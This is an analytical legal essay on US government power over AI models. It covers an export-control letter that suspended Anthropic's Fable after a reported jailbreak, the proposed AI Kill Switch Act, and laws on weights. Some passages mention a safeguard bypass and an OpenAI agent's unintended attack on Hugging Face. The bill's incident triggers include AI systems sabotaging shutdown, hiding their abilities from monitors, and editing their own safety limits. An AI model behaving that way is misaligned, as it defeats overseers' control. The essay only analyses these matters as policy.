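Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body. The government appears not to have published the evaluation.

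Anthropic said that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor, known flaws. In its tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Every model it tested could also write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not unlocked any of Mythos's special abilities. It added that no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak (a way of getting past safeguards), so treating one narrow jailbreak as grounds for withdrawal would stop almost all new releases.

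Both sides accept that the bypass existed, but they disagree about what else Fable would have done for someone who used it. Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about the flaws in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about what someone might have found in other software with the same technique. Anthropic also says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That would be awkward for the government, since Kessler had named CAISI as the source of its assessments, but this account of CAISI's opinion comes from Anthropic.

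To get the controls lifted, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask and what the model answers. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to its most capable new models and to provide computing power for government research. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

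### The legal basis for the letter

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which Kessler heads, administers US export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Exporters can usually look up whether a product needs a licence in the Export Administration Regulations. BIS can also add a licence requirement for a single company by sending it an is-informed letter, which is private, takes effect immediately and requires no prior public consultation.

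BIS has regularly used these letters to control sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters typically name particular customers that may be involved in developing weapons of mass destruction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter to Anthropic instead covered every foreign person.

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), allows BIS to require a licence for a specific export if there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach a military intelligence user, or serve a military intelligence purpose, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The second, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows the department to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

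The first provision fits the fear that foreign spies would use Fable to break into American networks. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, accepts that the models' reported abilities give this fear a factual basis. But it finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. BIS could reply that a ban limited to a few countries would be easy to evade, since a Chinese intelligence service might open an account through a company in Portugal. That argument is reasonable for anonymous customers, but it doesn't explain why the letter also covered Anthropic's foreign engineers, whom the company knows.

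The second provision, section 4817, requires an interagency and public notice process before the department identifies a technology for control. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked whether the department had followed that process. Rep. Liccardo's office published their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Kessler later confirmed that there was no interagency review and said none was necessary, because is-informed letters don't go through the same process as licence applications. That may be a good answer for a letter under section 744.22, but it doesn't explain how the department could also rely on section 4817 without following that section's procedure.

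### Whether remote use is an export

Both provisions apply to exports and similar transfers. A person in London who uses Fable types a question and receives an answer while the weights stay on a server, so it is unclear what Anthropic would have exported.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks export law fits the weights best, since they are the technology itself. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. BIS could use this rule to keep Anthropic's foreign engineers away from the weights, but ordinary customers never receive the weights. Such a control could exclude some of the people best able to repair the safeguards.

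BIS might instead treat the model's answers as the export. The regulations define technology partly as information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, and Rozenshtein notes that this arguably includes an answer that helps someone build tools for a cyberattack. A recipe or a translated email would be much harder to classify this way. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from the rest, a point on which the two sides disagreed.

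Under the broadest theory, access to the running model is itself an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds little support for this theory. The deemed export rule applies only if the company releases technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Fable customers do not see the model's weights, architecture or source code.

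The government's best answer is that access to Fable might be worth nearly as much as its weights if a Chinese company could copy much of its ability through distillation, which means training its own model on Fable's answers. The Harvard essay responds that the deemed export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, it argues, a conversation with a model shouldn't count as a release just because distillation is possible.

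BIS's own advisory opinions also support the objection. Opinions it issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, provided no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that they were still on BIS's website when the letter arrived.

Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would expressly give BIS this power. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (CM Trade Law, 2026), and it was still moving through Congress on July 30 (Freshfields, *Remote Access or Remote Possibility*, 2026). Its Senate sponsors say that current law "does not explicitly address" remote access (Sen. McCormick's office, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). Legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt, so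 the bill doesn't prove that BIS lacked the power. Together with the three opinions, though, it makes the department's reading hard to defend for ordinary customers.

Other laws might not have served the government better. The Biden administration had added certain model weights to the list of controlled technologies, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025. The Treasury can restrict some cloud services through economic sanctions, but the main sanctions statute protects the flow of "informational materials", which arguably include Fable's answers.

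### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

The first court challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada that had built its platform around Fable. It sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23, asking the judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026) reports that Legion said it had a contractual right to use the model and that the department had exceeded its powers under the export control statute.

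Legion would have faced a further obstacle because the Export Control Reform Act exempts the department from most of the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A claimant has to make a narrower case, for instance that officials acted entirely outside the law or violated the Constitution.

Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge ruled on whether remote access is an export, so BIS could send a similar letter at any time. A company that received one would have to comply at once or risk prosecution while it argued that the letter was unlawful.

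The episode may have influenced other developers. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI said it did so at the government's request. A presidential order of June 2 had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show new models to officials up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked what would make the next developer take part, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal".

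Anthropic said in its June 12 statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. Rozenshtein likewise argues that if the federal government wants to switch leading models on and off, Congress should set the standards and the procedure.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Ted Lieu, one of the four members who had questioned the Anthropic letter, introduced H.R. 9917 on July 23 with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026), complains that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Fable and Mythos. The bill would instead give the Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, an express shutdown power.

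The sponsors' text of U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), dated July 13, starts with the systems and companies it covers. An AI system is "covered technology" if developing it took computing that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company is a "covered entity" if it meets three conditions:

- it operates the technology, or a system that incorporates it;
- it makes the technology available to others through a hosted service, a programmatic interface or something similar;
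- it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue.

A company is exempt if it operates or offers the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

The revenue condition could exclude the newest models. Fable came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. Read literally, the bill would not have covered Anthropic for Fable until 2027. A court might read "such technology" more broadly, to include earlier Claude models. CISA could also fix the problem, because the bill requires it to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, taking into account the technology's abilities and how a company makes its weights available.

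Within the same 90 days, CISA would have to require covered companies to maintain the ability to stop the model from running, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down altogether. CISA would also have to consider requiring milder responses, such as slowing the model down, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. Moving to an earlier version could help a hospital that would otherwise lose a system it depends on.

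Bill Gates has dismissed the debate about kill switches as nontechnical, because models cannot yet take over computers and resist being shut down. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that Gates would prefer mandatory monitoring. He has a point about hosted models, since Anthropic could switch off Fable without a new law. The bill would contribute more by settling who may order a shutdown and when.

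### When the department could order a shutdown

The department could issue an order once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. It would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill lists four kinds of incident:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
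- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning controlled attempts to find a system's weaknesses, so companies don't have to report bad behaviour they provoke in such tests.

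The bill does not fit either the Fable episode or the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face in July very well, though its sponsors say it addresses both. Amazon's researchers had shown that Fable's safeguards could fail, but nobody had reported any harm, and a bypass that researchers find may count as structured testing. The department would have had to argue that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer did not intend. That argument seems weak when the model is doing what a user asked.

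Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) points out that the OpenAI incident also began in a test and involved a model the company had not released. The department could argue that the testing exclusion stopped applying when the agent reached another company's computers. It would have more trouble with the requirement that OpenAI offer the technology to others.

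The bill's triggers mostly concern what a model does against its developer's wishes, unlike export controls, which restrict who may obtain a technology. If a criminal used a hosted model to attack hospitals and caused $100 million in damage, the department could probably act on the grounds that the developer never intended the model to help. But if investigators found only that the model was capable of helping with such an attack, the department would have no clear power to order a shutdown.

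### Orders, appeals and penalties

An order would have to be proportionate to the incident. It could require the company to suspend one account or shut down the entire system. The company would have to notify operators and users as far as practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. CISA would check compliance through an audit, an inspection or technical records, and the department would report to Congress.

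The company would also have to preserve the weights, rather than delete them, along with the system's operating records. Investigators might need the weights to work out why a model had misbehaved, and the company could resume the service if the department reversed its decision. But the weights would be as dangerous as before if somebody stole them.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. If the department did not decide within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company would also have 60 days to challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic had no set procedure like this in June.

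The department could impose penalties of up to $2 million a day for most violations, such as failing to maintain the ability to shut a system down, and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company that earned $500 million a year from its model would lose that amount in 25 days. The department would have to give notice and a chance for a hearing before imposing a penalty, and a company would not be liable for a trivial violation that it corrected within 30 days. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the law.

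The bill has not become law. In late November it was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, after which it would have to be reintroduced. The bill may have better prospects in the next Congress, because Democrats will control both chambers and House Democrats have elected Lieu to their fourth-ranking post. But President Trump has threatened to veto Democratic legislation. In September the Senate blocked a separate bill by John Kennedy, a Republican, that would have required developers to install a shutdown mechanism.

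### Control of the servers

Neither the Anthropic letter nor the Kill Switch bill depends on who owns the weights. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic because it was the company that could give people access to the models. The bill would apply to a company because the company operates a system and earns money from it.

A developer doesn't have to own the servers to shut down a hosted model, either. Customers could reach Fable through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as Anthropic's own service, and access through the cloud services ended too. Anthropic needed enough control over each service to end access through it.

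California's legislature recognised this limit in 2024, when it passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of very large models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Developers of open-weight models feared that this would make them responsible for copies on other people's computers. In the final text, a full shutdown covered only training and the models and derivatives that the developer controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

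### The Kill Switch bill and the five holders

The model in the five-holder case would probably be too cheap for the bill to cover. Training it took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Suppose that each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour to rent:

6.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 4.4 million chip-hours.

4.4 million × $3 ≈ $13 million.

That is far below $100 million, even though the model gives expert help with breaking into networks. CISA could lower the threshold by rule, since the bill requires it to consider models' cybersecurity abilities. The table is based on the assumption that CISA has lowered the threshold or that the developer spent far more on computing than this estimate.

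| Holder | Operates the model? | Offers it to others as a service? | Earns $500 million a year from it? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Only if it earns enough |
| The model hub | No, if it only stores the file | It offers downloads, which may not count | Very unlikely | No |
| The cloud company | Yes, if it runs its own service | Yes | Unlikely from one model | Probably not |
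| The business | Yes | No, only its staff use it | No | No |
| The anonymous person abroad | Perhaps | Perhaps | No | No |

A developer that gave the weights away might fall outside the bill too, because many customers would run the model themselves or buy access from a cheaper cloud company. Twenty cloud companies could earn $2 billion a year from the same model, $100 million each, and none would meet the revenue condition.

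BIS can act regardless of a company's revenue, so it could send an is-informed letter to a small American cloud company that served the model to foreigners. The letter would rest on the same disputed claim that remote access is an export. If the developer had published the weights, the company could also argue that export controls no longer applied to the weights.

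## Laws on exporting, publishing or possessing weights

Some laws restrict a thing because of what it can do, regardless of who owns it. A person who finds a box of dynamite, for example, can't lawfully keep it without a licence. Governments have written similar rules for some kinds of information, including bomb designs and encryption programs. A rule of this kind for weights could bind every holder at once, but several of the existing rules become much weaker once the information is public.

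### The published exclusion

US export controls cover technology and software as well as goods, and they still apply to an American product after it leaves the country. A company in Dubai that passes US technology to a company in Tehran may need a US government licence. Even a product on no control list is subject to rules about who may receive it and for what purpose, as Cremean (2025) explains in *AI Export Controls*.

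Export controls do not cover published material, which eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines as unclassified technology or software that is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website, putting it in a public library or selling it to anyone who wants to buy it all count as publication. When a developer uploads weights to an open page under a licence such as Apache 2.0, the controls therefore stop applying to those weights, and the Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, can no longer require an export licence for them.

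Some releases are not publication, such as Meta's original release of LLaMA to approved researchers. Meta's later licences allow redistribution on certain conditions, such as giving each recipient a copy of the licence. BIS could argue that these conditions restrict dissemination, but the argument seems weak when anyone who accepts the conditions can share the file.

The exclusion is only a regulation, so BIS can narrow it and has already made two exceptions. BIS still controls some published encryption software. Since 2020, after years of litigation over files for printable guns, it has also controlled files posted online that are ready to load into a 3D printer or similar machine to make a firearm or its frame or receiver. It could write a similar exception for weights, which are also ready for a machine to run. An American developer might then need a licence before posting certain models,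 but weights that a Chinese developer trained and posted in China would mostly stay outside US law.

### The control on closed weights

BIS has tried once to control model weights as a class. Its AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, added entry 4E091 to the control list. The entry required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. It also covered some weights produced abroad, if the developer had trained them on advanced chips made with US technology.

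The entry did not cover published weights, and publishing one model could also exempt others. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that a closed model was exempt if it was trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. If a Chinese developer had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, an American company could have exported a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ without a licence under this entry. The reasoning was that withholding a model achieves little if foreigners can download one at least as advanced. But the amount of computing used in training is a rough measure of ability, and the closed model might have been much better at something dangerous.

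The model in the five-holder case took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, roughly a sixteenth of the threshold, so the entry would not have covered it even while its weights were secret.

In May 2025, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The entry stayed in the regulations until November 19, 2026, when BIS removed it in a new rule that mainly concerns chips and data centres, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). The new rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), confirms that BIS never enforced the earlier one. BIS can still act against a single unpublished model, as it did with its June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

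Cremean argues that agencies have imposed few controls on AI software because many would be ineffective. Before BIS controls an emerging technology, the export control statute requires officials to consider how far other countries have developed it, how a control would affect American development, and whether the control would limit the technology's spread abroad. A control would do little to limit the spread of a model that has already been published. Just Security adds that export controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, yet would do little about misuse at home, since downloading and using a model within the United States is not an export.

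These objections are strongest once the weights are public. If controls need the right chokepoint, as Khawam argues, the clearest one is the developer before it publishes the weights. A model hub could be another. The law firm Wiley says in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that making software available for download abroad has long counted as an export. A hub offering weights still subject to export controls could therefore be an exporter itself.

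### Whether a thief can publish a model

An intruder who posts a secret model's weights on a public website would end any BIS export licence requirement for everyone, if the upload counts as publication.

The wording of the exclusion favours that result, because it depends on whether the public can get the material and does not require the person who released it to own it or have permission. The State Department's separate rules for weapons technology do require authorisation, according to Centre Law Group's *Publication is not a Panacea*. A lawyer for someone who had downloaded the model would argue that the Commerce Department could have written the same requirement into its rules and did not.

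BIS would answer that a theft should not end an export control. It could argue that stolen weights always carry restrictions on dissemination, because trade secret law forbids people who know about the theft from passing them on. That argument might work in the first days after a leak. But as *Bunner* showed for the DVD program, trade secret protection fades once the information is generally known, and the restriction BIS relied on would then disappear, so the literal reading looks stronger once thousands of people have the file.

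The intruder may have broken export law in either case. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) revised its definitions of "published", "export" and related terms. According to *Get Ready Here They Come*, the same rule clarified that a hacker who uses a password or similar information to release controlled technology is responsible for the release, rather than the company attacked.

The answer matters most for people who get the weights later. General Prohibition Ten of the export regulations forbids anyone to store, use, buy or transfer a covered item if they know that somebody exported it illegally. Few other American rules could make a mere user stop running a model. A business that had read about the theft and knew the weights had left the country without a required licence might have to stop using them, even if it had no contract with the developer.

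The prohibition applies only while the weights are still subject to the regulations, so it doesn't apply if the upload counted as publication. The export must also have been illegal. Because the list has no entry for weights, most exports need a licence only if BIS has sent an is-informed letter, which binds the company that receives it. A thief who never received one might not have needed a licence to send the file to Portugal, for example.

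### China's draft exemption

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. The proposal would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers and simplify licensing for other open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's report *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*.

China's draft differs from the American rule in how it treats a first release. An American developer can take an ordinary model outside export control by publishing it, without asking permission. China's draft exempts what is already public, but the simplified procedure would have little purpose if new open-source releases never needed a licence. The draft therefore seems to let officials examine a listed technology before its developer publishes it, although the final version could change this. ChinaTalk reports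 that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

The two governments also treat hosted models differently. China's draft would cover deploying a restricted model overseas but not foreigners' use of it through a website or app. The US letter to Anthropic cut off that kind of access. Neither country's exemption provides a way to recover weights that are already public.

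### Sanctions and software that nobody owns

A government's power to impose sanctions can depend on ownership. The main US sanctions statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, lets the president block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. In August 2022 the Treasury used it against Tornado Cash, a service that pools people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't easily trace who sent what to whom. The Treasury said North Korean hackers had used the service to launder stolen money.

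Tornado Cash relied on smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that run automatically when someone sends them a transaction. In 2020 its developers permanently gave up the ability to change the most important ones. After that, nobody could alter or remove those contracts or stop a particular person from using them, and they kept running after the Treasury imposed sanctions.

Six users of the service sued. In *Van Loon v. Treasury*, decided in November 2024, the Fifth Circuit held that the unchangeable programs were not property because no one could own them. The court also rejected the Treasury's arguments that they were contracts or services, which its regulations count as property. A contract needs at least two parties, and the programs were tools that people used without anyone performing a service for them. The judges accepted that the 1977 statute fits modern technology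 poorly, but said Congress would have to update it. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

A published model resembles Tornado Cash in that its developer can't change other people's copies or stop anyone from using them, so the Treasury would face the same objection if it put a model's name on the sanctions list. But there was only one Tornado Cash, running on a shared network, whereas weights exist as separate copies, and whoever has a copy can alter it, delete it or refuse to share it. The Fifth Circuit distinguished the unchangeable programs from those somebody still controlled, so another court might decide that a single copy of a model is property even though the model as a whole is not. The Treasury would have a far easier case for freezing the computer that stores the copy.

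The Treasury could also sanction the developer. Americans would then have to avoid dealing in property in which the developer had an interest, so the weaker the developer's rights in the weights, the less the sanctions would affect people who already have the model. If a sanctioned foreign company has copyright in its weights, or continuing rights under a licence, an American business that runs the model may be dealing in the company's property. If the weights have no owner and the business never agreed to a licence, the business can argue that it is only using its own disk.

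The same problem could arise under a 2019 executive order that lets the Commerce Department prohibit Americans from acquiring, installing or using technology from companies under the jurisdiction of a foreign adversary. In June 2024 the department used this power to stop Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, from selling or updating its software in the United States. People who already had it could keep using it without penalty. The department might try to prohibit businesses from running a Chinese open-weight model, but the order applies only to transactions involving property in which a foreigner has an interest, including an interest in a contract. After *Van Loon*, a business with an unlicensed copy could reasonably argue that no foreigner had such an interest.

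Export controls avoid this difficulty because the statute behind them refers to commodities, software and technology, and BIS doesn't have to show that anyone owns them.

### Information that is secret from birth

The most far-reaching American control on information is the Atomic Energy Act. Its category of Restricted Data includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret as soon as it exists, no matter who produced it. A physicist who worked out a bomb design without seeing any government document would own the notebook but could not lawfully publish what was in it. It is a crime to disclose Restricted Data with reason to believe it will harm the United States or help another country. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens.

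Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treat the Act as a precedent for classifying dangerous AI research. They point out that nuclear secrecy began with scientists rather than officials. In 1940, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded researchers in the United States to withhold a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. The secrecy was valuable because it began before anyone had published the result.

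The Act might already apply to some weights. If a model could reliably produce a working design for a nuclear weapon, the government could argue that its weights contain Restricted Data, much as GEMA argued that weights contain songs. A court would have to decide how much a user may contribute before the design counts as the user's rather than the model's. No comparable statute covers knowledge of how to break into computer networks, so the model in the five-holder case would not be born secret.

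### United States v. Progressive

The government's main attempt to enforce the Act against a publisher failed. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland, a freelance journalist with no access to classified documents, had pieced the explanation together from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants.

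The government sued, and on March 26 Judge Robert Warren ordered the magazine not to publish the technical parts. He accepted that much of the information was already public, but found that Morland had put it together in a way that could help another country build a bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly delaying an article would do less harm than wrongly allowing one that might contribute to nuclear war.

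The order bound the magazine and the people working with it. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California who followed the case, set out much of the same information in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The government got an order against one student newspaper that planned to print the letter, but another paper, the *Press Connection* of Madison, Wisconsin, published it on September 16. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* printed Morland's article in November. No appeals court ruled on the injunction, and the government prosecuted nobody over the letter.

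The Atomic Energy Act already applied to Hansen and the *Press Connection*. But even when a law binds everyone, an official has to find the next publisher in time to stop them, and each new order took the government at least a few days. Publishing a copied weights file is much quicker than writing Hansen's letter was, because the publisher doesn't have to understand the file.

Someone who reads a secret bomb design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments also guard closely, but someone who has a model's weights needs only a computer powerful enough to run them.

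### The UK offence of possessing an image generator

A legislature can also prohibit possession, as it does with unlicensed explosives. The clearest example for AI models is an offence in the UK government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, that concerns AI tools for creating child sexual abuse images. English law already prohibited making or possessing the images, including realistic computer-generated ones, but it did not cover someone who had a model fine-tuned to produce them but had no images.

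Under the Bill, it is an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a generator "made or adapted" for creating such images or helping to create them. A generator can be a program or other electronic information, so the definition covers a weights file. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The offence does not depend on anyone owning the model, and the prosecution does not have to prove where it came from or that anyone has used it.

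The Bill protects people who handle these models to prevent or investigate crime. Developers and charities still could not check whether an ordinary model would produce abuse images without risking a crime. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment that would let it authorise AI developers and child protection organisations to run such tests.

The offence depends on what somebody made or adapted the model to do, rather than on everything it can do. This makes the offence workable, because millions of people who had downloaded Stable Diffusion 1.5 would not become criminals. That model can produce illegal images if a user tries hard enough, but its developers did not make it for that purpose. If someone has fine-tuned a derivative on abuse images, its purpose is usually obvious from its name, its description or the forum where people exchange it, and an ordinary person has no lawful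 use for it.

### Defining a prohibited model

Such an offence would be much harder to write for the model in the five-holder case. The developer made it for general use, and security teams could use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own networks. The person who removed its safeguards adapted it to refuse fewer requests, which isn't quite the same as adapting it for crime.

In Britain, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to make, supply or obtain a program or data intending it to be used for hacking, or to supply it believing that this is likely. A criminal who downloads the altered model to attack a hospital commits the offence at the moment of downloading, but a hobbyist who downloads it out of curiosity does not. Because the offence depends on what the person intends or believes, it gives the police no general power to remove the model from people's computers.

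Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 goes further and prohibits possessing a record of information likely to be useful to a terrorist, unless the person has a reasonable excuse. The prosecution doesn't have to show that the person planned an attack, but in 2009 the House of Lords limited the offence to information that by its nature is designed to provide practical help with terrorism. That ruling covers a bomb-making manual but not a railway timetable, even though a terrorist might find the timetable useful. A general model is more like the timetable, or perhaps like a library that contains a few bomb-making manuals.

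A legislature that wanted to prohibit a particular dangerous model could define it in several ways, each with drawbacks. It could list the file's digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents. Holders could check in seconds whether they had the prohibited file, but changing a single weight would change the fingerprint. The legislature could instead prohibit the named model and everything derived from it, which would cover altered copies, including harmless ones such as a version that a hospital had fine-tuned to write medical notes. Or it could prohibit any model that passes a test of hacking ability. That would match the danger best, but most people who download models can't run such a test, and it seems unfair to imprison someone for not knowing the result.

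The least bad ban on possessing weights would probably rely on a published list of named models and apply only to holders who knew, or ought to have known, that their copy descended from one of them. It could also give people time to delete their copies and exempt licensed security researchers.

### Whether weights are speech

In the United States, any law against publishing or possessing weights would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Such arguments go back to another export control case, from the 1990s, when the government classed strong encryption programs as weapons technology. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle, both as a paper and as source code, the form of a program that people write and read. He needed permission from the State Department, which refused.

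Bernstein won in the trial court and then, in 1999, in the Ninth Circuit. The appeals court reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another, just as mathematicians use equations. It expressly left open whether the same was true of object code. The full court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the dispute ended without a new ruling. Other courts have still followed the withdrawn opinion's reasoning about source code.

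Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that Bernstein's victory does not help people who publish weights, because weights are mainly used to make a machine do something and nobody reads them to learn an idea. A programmer can follow the source code of a small model in a few minutes, but even an expert looking at its weights sees only a long list of numbers, and has to run the model or analyse it with other software to learn anything. Rozenshtein borrows a comparison from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who says that handing over a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make padlocks speech.

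Weights might also count as scientific data, which people can publish freely even when it consists of unreadable numbers from an instrument. Rozenshtein replies that people use a seismograph's readings as a description of the world, but weights mostly as instructions to a computer. Mark and Scher similarly conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

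An essay in Lawfare takes the opposite view of large language models, arguing that they have a good claim to be "pure speech" because they are made from human expression and model expressive activity. If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The government would have to show that a restriction serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it.

The strength of the essay's argument depends heavily on the model. The argument has some force for a model that a novelist has fine-tuned to write in a particular voice, but much less for one that designs proteins, or for a derivative that people download because it will write attack code. Even a chatbot communicates ideas through its answers, which people can read without having the weights.

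The rights of readers and users may be the better argument against a ban. Rozenshtein accepts that the government could not prohibit the sale of a video game merely because nobody reads its object code. He thinks the problem is small for weights because most people use hosted models and don't need a copy. That answer is weaker now than it was in 2024. Hugging Face's security team had to use an open-weight model to investigate a break-in at the company, and a ban on such weights would have left it without one.

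Even if courts treated weights as speech, many restrictions might survive. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit held that the DVD program DeCSS was speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* notes that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions on source code, which is far more expressive than weights. Courts often apply intermediate scrutiny, which asks whether the restriction furthers an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. A ban on distributing one model that demonstrably helps people attack hospitals could well pass that test, while a ban on publishing any large model would be much harder to defend.

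A ban on possessing weights would be more vulnerable. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish someone for having obscene films at home, though it may punish distributing them. The main exception is that states may ban possession of real images of child abuse. The government would much prefer to establish that weights are not speech at all.

### Licences before publication

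A rule that requires permission before someone speaks is a prior restraint. American courts distrust prior restraints more than punishments after the event, because an official can silence a person without proving anything in court. Mark and Scher think that if the government classified AI research and forbade scientists to publish it, courts would treat this as a classic prior restraint, which is lawful only against a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A requirement to get a licence before releasing a model would be an administrative prior restraint. They expect courts to permit this if the procedure is fair, even if models count as speech.

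Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment safeguards from the start. This is sensible for governments as well as developers, because a court could strike down a licensing law without such safeguards years later by ruling that weights are speech, perhaps during a dispute over a dangerous model.

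The Supreme Court set out the usual safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them. The Court held that the board had to decide within a short, fixed time. If the board wanted to prohibit a film, it had to go to court itself and prove its case, and the court had to rule promptly. Other decisions require clear standards, so that officials can't refuse permission because they dislike the applicant.

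A law like this for weights might give an agency 30 days to test a model before release. If the agency found that the model gave expert help with attacks on hospitals, it would have to bring its evidence to a judge. Otherwise, the developer could publish on day 31. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic had none of these safeguards.

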